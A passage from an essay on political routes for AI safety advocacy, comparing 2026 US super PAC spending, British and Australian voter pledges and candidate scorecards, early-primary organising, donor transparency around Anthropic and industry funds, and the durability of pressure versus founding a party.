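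Research on campaigns suggests that the money has the best chance of working in primaries. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in 2018 and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero. Persuasion did sometimes work in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow their party. This fits a North Carolina primary in which Public First spent $1.6 million supporting the Democrat Valerie Foushee. She finished about 1,000 votes ahead, and the money probably helped her, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026).

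So the midterms are good evidence that supporting AI regulation did not ruin candidates' chances, and that the industry's money could not save Republicans in a bad year. They are little evidence that the safety side's money decided who controls Congress. A super PAC could test the effect of its spending by advertising in a randomly chosen half of similar districts, with some advertisements about AI and others about healthcare, and comparing the votes across all the districts. This would leave some friendly candidates without help, which is hard to explain to donors.

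### Voter pledges and scorecards

A cheaper way to influence politicians than founding a party is to show them how many of their voters care about AI safety. The AI Safety Voter Alliance, a British group with no ties to any party, asks voters to sign one of two pledges. The stronger commits them to vote, or withhold their vote, as the group recommends, and the weaker only to give its recommendations "substantial weight". According to the group's *Founding Statement*, anyone will be able to see how many people have signed in each constituency, and signers may withdraw at any time.

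The group bases its recommendations on a scorecard that grades candidates from A to F, with a question mark for those it knows too little about. Until Parliament votes on AI safety, the group has to judge candidates by other evidence. It wants licences for advanced systems, limits on computing power, legal liability for harm, and regulators who can halt dangerous development.

Britain has not held a general election since the group began, so nobody knows whether signers will keep their pledge. The pledge could matter in a few constituencies. Labour won Hendon by 15 votes in 2024 and Poole by 18, so two dozen organised voters could have changed either result. Most seats are much safer, and an MP who looks up the local count and finds nine signatures has little reason to worry. British MPs also usually vote as their party tells them, so an A grade for the local candidate may matter less than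 a promise from the party's leader.

Withholding a vote also puts less pressure on a candidate than switching. A supporter who stays at home reduces the candidate's lead over the nearest rival by one vote, while one who votes for that rival reduces it by two. But switching makes sense only if the rival is better on AI, and in many constituencies both leading candidates would get the same poor grade.

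Australians for AI Safety did not ask voters for such a promise when it graded candidates in 2025. The government later announced an AI safety institute but no binding rules. The campaigners had pointed out that Australia was the only signatory of the Seoul declaration that had not yet created an institute, so their scorecard at most sped up an existing commitment.

Humans in Control, an American group founded by Vael Gates in January 2026, is trying to build a base of voters first. Jon Warnow, who helped found the climate group 350.org, has been its director since August. The group is recruiting volunteers in states likely to vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries, where they can ask candidates of both parties what they would do about AI while the candidates are still forming their views. It hopes that whoever wins will take executive action in early 2029.

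A small number of voters can decide these early contests. In New Hampshire's 2020 Democratic primary, Bernie Sanders beat Pete Buttigieg by fewer than 4,000 votes out of about 300,000. A few thousand people voting only on AI could make every candidate there prepare an answer on the issue. The group admits that it is too early to say whether its volunteers will stay and build their own teams, and that organising alone would not produce an international agreement.

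### Pressure compared with a party

Either route can be cheap. The Australian scorecard needed a website and some volunteers, and a Dutch party needs a deposit of €11,250. Winning American elections is expensive either way. The groups that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million in 2026, about half of what Kuperman estimated a new party would pay for 5 per cent of a presidential vote. They helped elect several sympathetic members of Congress, while a party with 5 per cent would have had no members there.

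Over time, a party can become cheaper for its supporters. In Sweden and Germany, a party that does well enough in elections receives public money, and its members pay fees. A super PAC receives no subsidy, so it has to raise its budget again for every election.

Public First announced itself in November 2025, and a year later candidates it had supported had been elected to Congress. Of the parties compared earlier, only the Pim Fortuyn List entered government that fast. But elected candidates still have to change the law. Michigan Public quotes the researcher Molly White, who doubted that Bores, as a junior member, could have had much effect on the law even if he had won. The Anti-Saloon League also won elections within a few years, but it needed two more decades to get a national ban.

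**Donors.** The most serious objection to the American version of this route is that Anthropic, which trains some of the most powerful AI models in the world, funds part of the safety side. Anthropic might gain from rules that it already meets and its rivals do not, and it would lose a great deal from a halt to development. Carson wants binding federal rules and has said that a comprehensive federal law could reasonably replace state ones. His network does not campaign for a ban on superintelligence, possibly because such a ban has little chance in Congress, but voters cannot know whether Anthropic's interests also played a part.

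Anthropic says that its gifts may not pay for election campaigns. The restriction has less effect than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for a nonprofit's educational work, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Public First's other donors are mostly anonymous, although it asks AI companies to be transparent. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated early in the campaign that at least $5.5 million had reached Public First's super PACs from undisclosed donors, while Leading the Future named all of its donors. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First passed nearly $10 million more to the super PAC that backed Bores, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

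The industry's side depends just as heavily on its donors. Curi reports that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation from Leading the Future in September after technology workers objected, and the network ended the campaign with just over $20 million.

Campaigners can limit the problem by refusing some of the money. Humans in Control accepts donations from employees of the leading AI companies but not from their founders or top executives. A party would face the same choice, and a single rich donor could have even more influence over a small party. James Goldsmith, for example, paid for most of the Referendum Party. The Anti-Saloon League's church collections gave it a broader base of donors than either group, though it also took large gifts, including from the Rockefellers.

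Politicians who give way under pressure can change their minds when the pressure stops. In Bouton and colleagues' data, senators moved towards the minority who cared most about a single issue as an election approached, and voted more as they pleased early in the next term. A safety institute that Congress established by law can survive such a reversal, because closing it would take another law. A pause on superintelligence might not, since presidents and senators would have to keep defending it for years against companies that wanted to resume. A party with seats can object throughout a term, in committees and in budget talks, and nobody has to persuade its members again after each election.

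The Anti-Saloon League kept its influence over Congress through the 1920s, but its donations fell once it had won Prohibition. By 1932, rich opponents of Prohibition had copied its method and were backing candidates of either party who promised repeal, and many voters wanted the jobs and tax revenue that legal beer would bring. The states ratified the repeal in December 1933, less than fourteen years after the ban took effect. A party's seats are not secure either, and UKIP got its referendum mostly by frightening the Conservatives from outside Parliament.
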